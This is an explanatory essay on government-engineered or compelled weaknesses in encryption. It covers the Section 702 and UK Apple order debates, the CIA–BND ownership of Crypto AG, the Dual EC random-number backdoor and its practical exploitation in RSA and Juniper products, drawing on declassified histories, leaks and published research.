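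Yahoo's case is the closest precedent. The FISA Court held in 2008 that directives remained in effect after the Protect America Act expired and that it could still enforce them. The Court of Review upheld the result without ruling on that question, so the precedent is not quite complete. The current law is clearer than the Protect America Act because it expressly preserves companies' protection from lawsuits.

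The court's March 2026 opinion was still secret in early December, although the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to declassify it within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden read their letter into the Congressional Record on April 30. CyberScoop reported that the judges had objected to filtering tools like the FBI's and said that using them to look for Americans must count as a search. The administration planned to appeal. Congress has been debating whether to require a warrant for such searches while the public cannot read the latest ruling on how agencies conduct them.

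If the approval runs out and Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. In a letter of June 6, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If such an order asked companies to help without a court's approval, those companies would face much the same decision as the telephone companies did in 2001.

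In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, said the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

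Opponents wanted a separate debate on renewing Section 702. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, argued against attaching the renewal to a bill that Congress could hardly reject. EFF and more than 25 other groups also asked for a warrant requirement and a ban on agencies buying Americans' data from brokers to get around it. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. On November 18, negotiators had still not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

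### Apple's secret order in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary order a company to maintain the technical ability to give the authorities data. A senior judge must approve the order, and the company may not disclose the order's existence without permission. The authorities still need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. Section 702 mainly gave the US government data that companies could already access, whereas a British order can restrict how a company designs its products.

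In January 2025 the Home Office served such an order on Apple. The Washington Post revealed it the following month, citing unnamed sources. The order reportedly required Apple to be able to provide encrypted backups from users anywhere in the world, including those protected by Advanced Data Protection, which Apple could not read. To comply, Apple would have had to weaken the encryption.

Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain on February 21, two weeks after the story appeared. It could not discuss the order, but said it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would. Withdrawing the feature left British customers with less protection, but they knew about the change. A hidden change would have left them relying on encryption that no longer worked as Apple had promised.

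Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025, two months after the press reported the order, the tribunal refused and confirmed that Apple had brought a claim. Yahoo had waited almost five years for official confirmation of its own case.

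Apple had an advantage that Yahoo had lacked, because another government, the US, objected that the order threatened Americans' privacy. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the order. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new one in September, this time limited to British users' backups.

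## What the CIA's and BND's own histories showed about Crypto AG

From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm whose customers were mostly governments. It sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The agencies wanted to read those messages, so they secretly controlled the firm's management and weakened many of its machines. They also split its profits. Yahoo and Apple could at least challenge their secret orders in court, but Crypto had no orders to challenge because the agencies owned it. They called the operation Thesaurus, and from 1987 Rubicon.

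Most of the evidence comes from two internal documents, a 96-page history that CIA historians finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on them in February 2020. The Post's article also ran in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The Post's reporters read both documents in full, but their source let them publish only excerpts. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* is a longer account based on the same papers, written by two Dutch experts who had advised the journalists on technical matters.

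The CIA and BND declined to comment, but US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Both histories present the operation as a triumph. They are most convincing on matters that embarrass the agencies, such as quarrels and lies to customers, and less so on how much the operation achieved.

### From a handshake to a contract

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that the US Army adopted. He was a close friend of William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker. After the war Hagelin designed a better machine, the CX-52, whose wheels moved irregularly. The Americans could not break it with their existing methods and feared losing access to much of the world's secret traffic if he sold it freely.

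In January 1950 Friedman suggested that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and weaker ones to the others. In return Hagelin would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. The CIA's historians dated the agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951, when the two men shook hands on it. But according to Crypto Museum, the committee responsible for American codebreaking turned Friedman down in 1950, because its members did not trust Hagelin, and again in June 1951. Hagelin went ahead as if he had a deal.

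The accounts also disagree about how well Hagelin kept the agreement. According to the Post, he honoured it from the start. Crypto Museum reports that in 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

The CIA put the arrangement in writing in November 1960. NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden could buy anything, and a chart set out what Hagelin could sell to everyone else. One account puts his payment at $855,000 plus a retainer of $70,000 a year, and the other puts it at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year. The agencies later agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give some customers worse advice than others on using the machines securely.

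### Who owned the company

By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies and wanted to settle the company's future. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy it together with the Germans, and Hagelin told the CIA about the offer. Two years later a German official, Wilhelm Göing, asked the Americans to join. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, agreed on condition that the French stayed out.

The BND bought the company on June 4, 1970, and transferred half the shares to the CIA on June 12. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million. The Post's figure of $5.75 million is probably the same price converted at the 1970 exchange rate.

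The buyers hid behind several layers of intermediaries:

1. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG. Its shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so no register named the owner.
2. A Liechtenstein law firm, Marxer and Goop, fronted for the holding company. As far as the lawyers knew, the buyer was a German trustee company.
3. The trustee company believed it was working for the West German government's property administration, which the BND used as cover.
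4. The BND held the shares and passed half of them to the CIA without telling the trustee.

The lawyers may have guessed more than this. According to the BND history, their annual fee was mostly for "their silence and acceptance".

Siemens, the German electronics company, was supposed to pose as the owner. The BND was short of money, so it asked Siemens to pay for half the company, but Siemens backed out in December 1969. The BND then told the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who found the money. Siemens did agree to claim ownership if anyone became too curious, and to provide an advisory board through which the German cipher service could influence Crypto's designs. Siemens received 5 percent of Crypto's sales.

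Motorola joined in 1974 to build a machine around one of its microprocessors. Its chief executive knew the work was for US intelligence, but the agencies let him think Siemens owned Crypto. The US government promised to cover any losses. Siemens and Motorola chose to help, but most of Crypto's own employees did not know they were helping intelligence agencies.

On Crypto's new board, only Sture Nyberg, who ran the company, knew about the CIA's involvement. The CIA and BND made the important decisions at their own meetings. The BND kept the accounts and handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

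### How the agencies weakened the machines

The agencies began changing the machines five years before they bought the company. In 1965 Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, designed a new version of the CX-52. The old version sometimes repeated its pattern after a short time, which made it easy to break. Jenks's version ran much longer before repeating, but its pattern was one the NSA could predict. Crypto advertised it as more secure, and Hagelin kept quiet about the flaw.

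Electronic machines offered more room for this kind of trick. Many of them used a shift register, a row of ones and zeros that works as follows:

1. The key sets the starting row.
2. At each step the row moves along one place, and the digit that drops off the end becomes part of the output.
3. The machine fills the empty place by combining digits from chosen positions in the row.
4. It mixes the output with the message. A receiver with the same key can produce the same digits and remove them.

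The output looks random, but how hard it is to break depends on which positions the designer chooses. Jenks realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output seemed never to repeat but in fact repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The NSA designed the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic model, the H-460, this way.

Crypto's machines had to be good enough to protect customers from everyone except the agencies. According to the BND history, flaws in the algorithms that scrambled messages had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", and Crypto had to be able to pass off any that were found as mistakes. Customers had to take much of what they bought on trust, whereas outsiders could examine the mathematics of a published random-number standard that the NSA was later suspected of weakening.

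Crypto made at least two versions of its products, not all of them secure. The original plan allowed all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland to buy the secure ones, but the NSA kept removing countries from the list. By the late 1980s, it had removed Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Belgium. BND officials disliked spying on allies. One of them complained that, for the Americans, "in the world of intelligence there were no friends".

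The best-documented flaw that had to be replaced was in the HC-500 series, launched in 1977. Jenks had designed the machines' algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto engineer who knew nothing about the CIA, found that he could break it by comparing 100 characters of a scrambled message with the original text. This was a serious weakness, because codebreakers can often guess part of a message, such as a standard greeting. Crypto had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines.

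The NSA quickly designed a replacement that resisted Spörndli's method but took the agencies more effort to break. For the portable model, it came on three chips that a technician had to solder into each machine. In June the Argentine navy also found the weakness and summoned Crypto's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires. He offered the new chips, and the Argentines accepted. According to Crypto Museum, they really wanted to use the flaw against their neighbours and didn't want Crypto to warn them. In 1981 Crypto released a third algorithm, which could withstand an advanced version of the attack but was as easy for the agencies to break as the first.

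In nearly all the machines, the backdoor was a weak algorithm, and the agencies still had to intercept messages and break them. The Post reported that the NSA never programmed machines to reveal their keys. Crypto Museum found one exception, a voice scrambler called the CSE-280, with a German-designed weakness that hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

### The engineers who noticed

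Crypto's chief executives knew who owned the company, but they had to manage engineers who did not. Management often told the engineers to replace their own algorithms with weaker ones from outside, and implied that these came from Siemens. In 1978, for example, Spörndli designed an improvement to a machine that the Egyptians had complained about. The improvement made the machine unbreakable, so Crypto sent Egypt an NSA modification instead.

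Peter Frutiger, the head of research, caused the agencies more trouble. He repaired the Syrian army's voice scramblers, and the NSA suddenly could not read Syrian messages. Wagner fired him in March 1977. The CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet. Its historians wrote that Frutiger had worked out the secret himself, but in 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known all along, had cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had left for reasons of conscience. His name appears in the minutes of a 1975 meeting with American officials, which supports part of his story.

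The Swiss authorities received an accurate warning in 1977, the year of Frutiger's dismissal. GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, found that Crypto's former head of research had approached the federal police through army contacts. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered it to put weaknesses in machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but the office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later it reported that the circuits did not match the user manual but that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, and the inquiry gradually stopped.

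Wagner had hired an engineer, Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials thought "too bright to remain unwitting". She soon designed an algorithm that they feared they could not break, and the factory had built 50 machines with it before management noticed. Crypto sold those 50 to banks and used a weakened version in the rest. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do as it liked. They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, which was close to the truth, and they asked fewer questions after that.

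The agencies then decided they needed a respected mathematician inside the firm who knew the secret. Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a professor who admired the United States. In 1979 he came to Munich for what looked like a job interview with Crypto and Siemens, and during a lunch break two intelligence officers told him who really owned the company. He agreed on the spot to help. About every six weeks he met NSA and German codebreakers to work out new algorithms, then took the designs back to Crypto's engineers, few of whom felt able to argue with him. He wrote the third HC-500 algorithm.

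Widman kept some independence. According to Crypto Museum, he refused to weaken machines for certain customers and insisted on sharing the technical secrets with Sweden. Most executives who knew about the operation took no extra money for it, but the CIA secretly paid Widman and increased the amount as he approached retirement.

### What the agencies could read

The Daily Herald article says more than 120 countries were Crypto customers. *Operation Rubicon*, a summary by University of Warwick researchers Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives a figure of over sixty. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries and the United Nations as targets named in the documents, but the list's compilers think the real number was higher. The Daily Herald's figure may include countries that bought secure machines or became customers later. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto.

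The figures for the intelligence gained measure different things. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. In 1977 the NSA could read 57 percent of all the coded messages it intercepted, and officials estimated that it could have read at most 29 percent without the operation. By about 1980 it could read 96 percent of the traffic from the electronic machines that the agencies had influenced, compared with 50 percent from the CX-52 and about 7 percent from new machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss rival.

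The agencies calculated all these numbers themselves. The gap between Crypto and Gretag is good evidence that the weaknesses worked, but the 29 percent figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A high percentage also doesn't show that the messages were important.

Iran is the strongest example of a useful target. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, said the agency could answer President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions roughly 85 percent of the time, because Iran and Algeria, which was acting as go-between, both used Crypto machines. The NSA later read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages. The Post and Crypto Museum both give a total of about 19,000 messages, but the Post spreads them over the whole Iran–Iraq war and Crypto Museum assigns them to 1988 alone, so the yearly volume is uncertain.

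The account of the 1982 Falklands War is less certain. According to the CIA history, which gives no details, the United States broke Argentine messages and passed intelligence to Britain. Crypto Museum later reported that the NSA had refused to help and that the Dutch navy had shown the British how to break the machines. If so, the machines' flaws still helped Britain win, but the CIA history gives the United States too much credit.

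*Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) calls the use of Crypto AG probably one of the most successful intelligence operations of our time. The volume of intercepted messages alone makes that believable. It is much harder to judge how much those messages changed American or German decisions, because the histories rarely describe how officials used them.

### What they learned about abuses

Some of Crypto's best customers were military governments that murdered their opponents. In the 1970s, the secret police of several South American countries ran Operation Condor, a joint campaign to abduct and kill exiles. In *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, Kornbluh (2020) argued that the intercepts could show what happened to people who disappeared and help convict those responsible. Kornbluh works for the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records.

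One of the murders took place in Washington, where a car bomb killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt in September 1976. The NSA resisted requests from the FBI and the Justice Department for help with the investigation. More than a year later, the prosecutor complained in a secret memo that an agency might be holding back relevant information. None of this shows that the NSA had read a warning of the attack.

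The published excerpts do not settle what officials knew about such crimes or when. The CIA's historians mostly avoided the subject. An agency that could read a government's messages had a reason to stay silent about them, since acting on one could reveal that someone had broken the code. But officials sometimes took that risk. When intercepts suggested that Libya was paying President Carter's brother, Inman told the Justice Department. In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages on television to justify bombing Libya. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and after the speech it grew more suspicious of its own.

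Kornbluh proposed that the CIA declassify its history of the operation, and that the CIA and NSA release the related intercepts by topic, starting with human rights cases. Until they do, outsiders can show that the agencies could read these governments' messages, but can seldom show which ones they read.

### Bühler's arrest and the German exit

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's top salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, and Iran held him for nine months. He did not know that the machines were rigged. The Post presented his arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. But Crypto Museum notes that the Iranians never accused him of selling rigged machines, and that the CIA later thought they had seized him to bargain for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. Iran started buying from Crypto again almost immediately after the affair, which fits the CIA's explanation better.

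Iran wanted $1 million to release Bühler. The BND paid all of it because the White House would not let the CIA contribute half. Crypto fired Bühler two months after he got home, and he told reporters he suspected German and American intelligence of having access to the machines. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss television. Crypto's new chief executive, Michael Grupe, also went on television and denied claims he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought Grupe's performance might have saved the operation.

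The Swiss federal police reopened their inquiry and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German money, but reported in May 1995 that they had failed to identify the true owners.

By then the Germans had left. The affair had frightened them, and they expected outrage in Europe if their role came out. The company had also stopped making money, which mattered more to the BND than to the CIA. The CIA bought the BND's shares for about $17 million and became the sole owner on June 30, 1994.

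The former partners give different accounts of what happened next. The CIA says it kept sharing intelligence from the machines, as it had promised. A BND officer said that the Americans changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them, and that the BND would have lost its access entirely without help from Sweden.

### Why Crypto survived the early reports

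In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published "Rigging the Game", an investigation of Crypto's links with the NSA. Its reporters had the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola attended by Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer posing as a consultant. Grupe dismissed the story as "pure invention". The article was the best public evidence about the company before 2020, but it showed only that the NSA had helped design machines, not that the CIA owned the firm.

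At least half a dozen governments suspended or cancelled contracts in these years, among them Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Others stayed, partly because Crypto usually had a believable explanation. After the Falklands War, Widman plausibly told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler. He also lied that their main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying.

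Customers who wanted to switch also had few safe choices. Western agencies had influence over many of Crypto's competitors, according to the documents Crypto Museum read. Egypt turned to an Austrian supplier that the BND controlled at the time. The agencies could not control Gretag, another competitor, so they spread damaging stories about its machines. Poorer governments often lacked experts who could test a machine, or never got around to replacing the ones they had.

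People were also reassured that other customers stayed with Crypto. Andreas Linde, the Swedish businessman who bought part of the company in 2018, had heard the rumours but assumed that governments had tested the machines thoroughly and would have dropped them if they were unsafe. If many customers reasoned like this, each was relying on checks that the others had not made.

Finally, Crypto did not have to make a profit to survive. By the mid-1990s it would have gone bankrupt without American money. The reports may well have seriously damaged the business, but its owner was willing to pay for the intelligence.

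### The sale

The company became less useful as governments moved to encryption software, and in 2018 its owner broke it up. Several managers bought the Swiss part, now called CyOne, which sells only to the Swiss government. Linde bought the international business and the brand. Current and former officials put the total value of the sales at $50 million to $70 million. The histories end long before 2018, so the evidence that the CIA stayed until then comes from those officials.

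Linde said nobody had told him who the sellers were, and that he felt betrayed. The Swiss government suspended his company's general export licence, and in July 2020 the company announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees. GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension. The exposure of the operation therefore harmed people who had apparently known nothing about it, after the CIA had already sold the business.

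### What Swiss intelligence knew

GPDel published its report on November 10, 2020. Its members had more evidence than the journalists because they could question 32 current and former officials and read intelligence files stored in a former military bunker. They found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service set out to break the weak machines itself after it learned in 1993 who owned Crypto. It later got the technical details it needed, with American consent.

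Within the service, only the head and one or two others knew at any one time. When the federal police were investigating Crypto in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. Its head also withheld the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, in a written briefing that March. GPDel concluded that the service had put its own interests and its relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal inquiry, and had no right to do so.

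Later officials learned the secret slowly. Markus Seiler, the first director of the merged intelligence service, heard about the weak machines in 2010. In 2017 he refused to take a colleague's written note with more details and options for action. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, asked for a full report in 2019 and told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, that August. The cabinet learned of it only in November, when journalists were already working on the story. The Local (2020) reported parliament's view that the government nevertheless shared responsibility for Crypto's exports.

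GPDel reasoned that Swiss and American intelligence had acted by agreement, which made this a joint effort even though the Swiss never owned shares. It held that such cooperation was legal, but that ministers should have decided whether the benefits were worth the risk to Switzerland's neutrality and the company's staff. It judged that the benefits were real, and Philippe Bauer, a member of the delegation, cited a hostage crisis in Libya as an example, according to Swissinfo.

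The inquiry also examined the CIA history's claim that Villiger had known who owned Crypto and had "kept his mouth shut" (quoted in Swissinfo's *Former Swiss defence minister denies knowledge of Crypto-CIA links*). Villiger denied it. GPDel traced the claim to Crypto's managers, who believed that one of their directors, the politician Georg Stucky, had told him. Villiger thought he had spoken to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing about its owners, and Stucky said he himself had not known who owned it. GPDel could not establish what the two men had said to each other. The CIA's historians had apparently reported a second-hand belief as fact, and other statements about people outside the operation may have the same weakness.

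Switzerland seems to have received secure machines from Crypto, partly because its experts could inspect them. But in the 2000s the defence ministry discovered that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure machines to the federal government. SRF identified the firm as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), and reported that its customers had included the bank UBS and the Swiss intelligence services. Crypto Museum lists Omnisec as another company that the CIA owned.

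## What mathematical analysis showed about a weakened random-number standard

Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers, came from the NSA and was part of a published US standard from 2006 to 2014. Unlike Crypto AG's machines, it was open to outside inspection, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly how its design could hide a backdoor.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

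An encryption key is usually a long random number. Anyone who can predict the key can read the messages encrypted with it, however strong the encryption method is. Computers also send some random numbers unencrypted, for example to make each new connection different from the last.

A computer collects a little randomness from unpredictable physical events, then uses a generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. The generator follows fixed rules, so anyone who learns its state, the secret number it is working from, can calculate all its later output. The same generator often makes both the public numbers and the secret keys, so an eavesdropper sees some of its output. A safe generator must make it impossible to work out the state from that output.

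### How Dual EC works, and how to break it

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Adding two points by a special rule gives another point on the curve. Multiplying a point P by a number s means adding s copies of P together, which gives the point sP. Computers do this quickly. The security of the method depends on how hard it is to find s from P and sP.

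The standard lists two public points, P and Q. In its usual version, the state s is a secret number of 256 bits, and each round has two steps:

1. The generator calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240, which make 30 bytes.
2. It calculates sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

An eavesdropper who sees the output normally cannot find s, and so cannot calculate sP. But an eavesdropper who knows a number d such that P = dQ can get to sP without ever learning s:

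1. Try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. Each gives a candidate for the x-coordinate of sQ.
2. Use the curve's equation to find the matching y-coordinate. About half the candidates have none, which leaves roughly 32,000 possible points.
3. Multiply each point by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and its x-coordinate is the generator's next state.
4. Use each possible state to predict the next output, and discard those that predict it wrongly.
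5. Run the generator from the surviving state to obtain all its later output, including secret keys.

Discarding those bits adds little protection, because a computer can make 65,536 guesses almost instantly. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, reported that 32 bytes of output identified the generator's state in every experiment. They suggested dropping about half the bits, which would have left too many possibilities to try.

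Each of the two points, P and Q, is a multiple of the other on this curve, so a number d relating them always exists. Finding d from P and Q alone means solving the same hard problem that protects the generator's state. A designer can avoid that problem by choosing d first and using it to calculate one point from the other. The points look the same whether or not the designer kept d, so mathematical analysis can show that a backdoor was possible but not who, if anyone, could use it.

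### The warnings

The designers could have removed most suspicion by deriving Q from a published string of text, so that nobody would know how it related to P. In October 2004 John Kelsey, who helped write the standard at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked a colleague in industry, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key". He said the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q another way and that he was not allowed to discuss that idea publicly.

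Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed this history in *Dual EC* from emails and drafts that NIST released. Kelsey was not an expert in this branch of mathematics. In one draft he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. He later said he hadn't seen why Johnson's answer mattered.

Two researchers at the Canadian firm Certicom had found the weakness by January 2005, when the company applied for a patent on ways to exploit and prevent it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, and Bernstein and colleagues concluded that the NSA knew of the weakness by April 2005. The application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but attracted little notice.

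Ferguson had also raised the problem with a standards committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other points, but recommended against doing so and would not certify products that used them. Companies therefore had to use the NSA's points to sell certified Dual EC products.

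Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007 and said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the problem to a wider audience. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard. But the lack of evidence meant little, because the published points would not show whether anyone had d.

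### What the leaked papers added

The case against the NSA became much stronger in September 2013, when newspapers reported on more of Snowden's files. *Revealed*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, said that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. According to the memos, the NSA had pushed the standard on an international body, described the effort as "a challenge in finesse" and eventually become the "sole editor". This fits the public record from 2003, when the US delegation to the International Organization for Standardization objected to an entire draft on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved, and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC.

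The published budget pages, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), show that the NSA requested $254.9 million for a project whose tasks included inserting "vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influencing standards. They don't mention Dual EC or RSA, the security firm that reportedly took money to favour it. The pages are good evidence that the agency weakened commercial products as a matter of policy, but the link to Dual EC depends on memos that reporters described.

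Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself, and that he had told the standards committee nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. The method was indeed slow, and mathematicians had shown in 2006 that its output was slightly biased. But his account does not explain why the NSA discouraged a safer way of choosing Q, or why it would pay a company to make such a poor generator the default. Nobody has published d, so that the NSA had it is only an inference, though a strong one.

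In one statement, NIST denied that it had knowingly weakened encryption and advised people to stop using Dual EC, according to Truthout's *Government Standards Agency Strongly Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard*. It removed the method in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and "a lack of public confidence in the algorithm", as quoted in EPIC's *Tech Standard Dropped Because of Suspected NSA Influence* (2014). In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), Kostyuk and Landau found that the affair made some governments and companies more eager to write their own standards, though most people kept using NIST's.

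### The RSA contract

In December 2013, Reuters (2013) reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a toolkit other companies used to add encryption to their products. The report cited two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. An official familiar with the approval process said the NSA had then used the government's early adoption of Dual EC to argue for NIST's approval.

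The deal surprised people in the industry because RSA had led the opposition to the Clipper Chip, a government plan in the 1990s for encryption devices that officials could unlock. By the time of the contract, many of RSA's best engineers had left. Former employees told Reuters that business managers had handled the contract and that nobody raised an alarm. Several said government officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance.

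RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to use "a known flawed random number generator", and said it had never intended to weaken its products. It didn't say whether it had received the money. RSA said it chose Dual EC in 2004, when it considered the NSA a trusted partner, and that customers could always select another generator. Reuters' revenue figures suggest the contract dates from about 2006. If both dates are right, RSA may have taken the money for a decision it had already made.

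RSA's claim that it did not know of the flaw when it signed is probably true, as Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, concluded. It is much harder to excuse RSA for leaving Dual EC as the default for six years after the warning became public in August 2007. RSA said it had relied on NIST's judgment, but NIST had only kept Dual EC as one of four approved generators and had not recommended it as a default.

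RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, later said the default had helped customers meet government certification requirements. Any of the other three generators could presumably have done the same. At least nine speakers withdrew from RSA's 2014 conference, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). None of this proves that RSA knew the NSA had a key, but it does show that a company can unknowingly expose its customers if it lets a paying agency influence a technical choice and then ignores public warnings.

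### How fast the attack works on real products

A weakness in a generator is useful to an eavesdropper only if products reveal enough of its output. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) tested this on TLS, the system that protects most web connections. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends some random numbers openly and uses others to create secret keys.

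The researchers did not know d for the official points, so they chose their own secret number, calculated a new Q from it and put that point into each product. They then recorded connections and tried to recover the keys on a small cluster of 16 processors.

| Software | Longest time needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds | Reveals a complete 30-byte output |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes | Reveals only 28 bytes in a row |
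| Windows SChannel | 63 minutes using several connections, 3 hours using one | Reveals incomplete outputs |
| OpenSSL, after repair | From about 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer | Adds the time and other data, which the attacker may have to guess |

With two more bytes missing, the attacker had to try 65,536 times as many values. OpenSSL's version of Dual EC could not run until the researchers fixed a bug, which suggests that few people, if any, had used it. Only the RSA products used Dual EC by default.

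The attack worked on recorded traffic, so an agency could store connections and break them later. For most of the products, the electricity for one attack would have cost no more than a dollar. In some configurations, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

Checkoway and colleagues generated their own points and recovered the numbers in real products. A month after they posted their results, George said he had challenged critics to do this "in real life" and that nobody had. The experiments proved that someone who knew d could break these products, but not that anyone had done so.

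They also could not tell how many people were exposed. In a scan of 8 million web servers, only 386 showed the mark that BSAFE for Java leaves by default. This suggests few public websites used that product, but the scan would have missed servers with the mark turned off and products other than web servers.

Two changes would have made the attack easier. In 2007 NIST added a step to Dual EC that was meant to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the generator's internal state. The step also restored the backdoor in some cases where fresh data would have blocked it. Bernstein and colleagues described a simpler repair that would have protected the numbers without helping an attacker. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote Extended Random, a proposal for TLS connections to reveal more random data. BSAFE for Java contained code for it, though RSA had switched it off in the version that Checkoway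 and colleagues tested. Both changes are suspicious, but the attacks in the table work without them.

### How someone else took over the weakness at Juniper

In its budget request, the NSA claimed that its changes left products secure against everyone who did not know about the changes. Dual EC seemed to fit that claim unusually well. Someone who finds an ordinary flaw can often exploit it, but an outsider who fully understood Dual EC still needed the secret number d to exploit it.

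In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which organisations used to encrypt private traffic sent over the internet. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), the firewalls had apparently contained a generator based on Dual EC for several years, and someone had altered the code in 2012.

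Green and others reverse-engineered the software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) traced the weakness to a change in one of the curve points. Maskiewicz identifies the point as Q in a thesis with the same title. An intruder who chose a secret number first and calculated the new Q from it could read recorded traffic from the firewalls. Replacing Q created a new backdoor with a new key, so the intruder did not need to steal anyone else's d or solve the hard problem.

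Green had warned in 2013 that an agency that builds a backdoor is "not the only one to exploit it". The Juniper case is the best evidence for that warning, although an intruder who could edit Juniper's code could have weakened it in other ways, and the same unauthorised code included an ordinary backdoor in the password check. But because Dual EC was already in place, the intruder only had to replace some constants, which is harder to notice than new code. The altered software may have been in use for up to three years before Juniper announced the problem.

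The researchers could explain how the new point on the curve made the traffic readable, but they again could not tell from the mathematics who had chosen it, which was the main question. Juniper released repaired software and declined to say more about the break-in.

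## What declassified programme histories showed about Cold War defence firms

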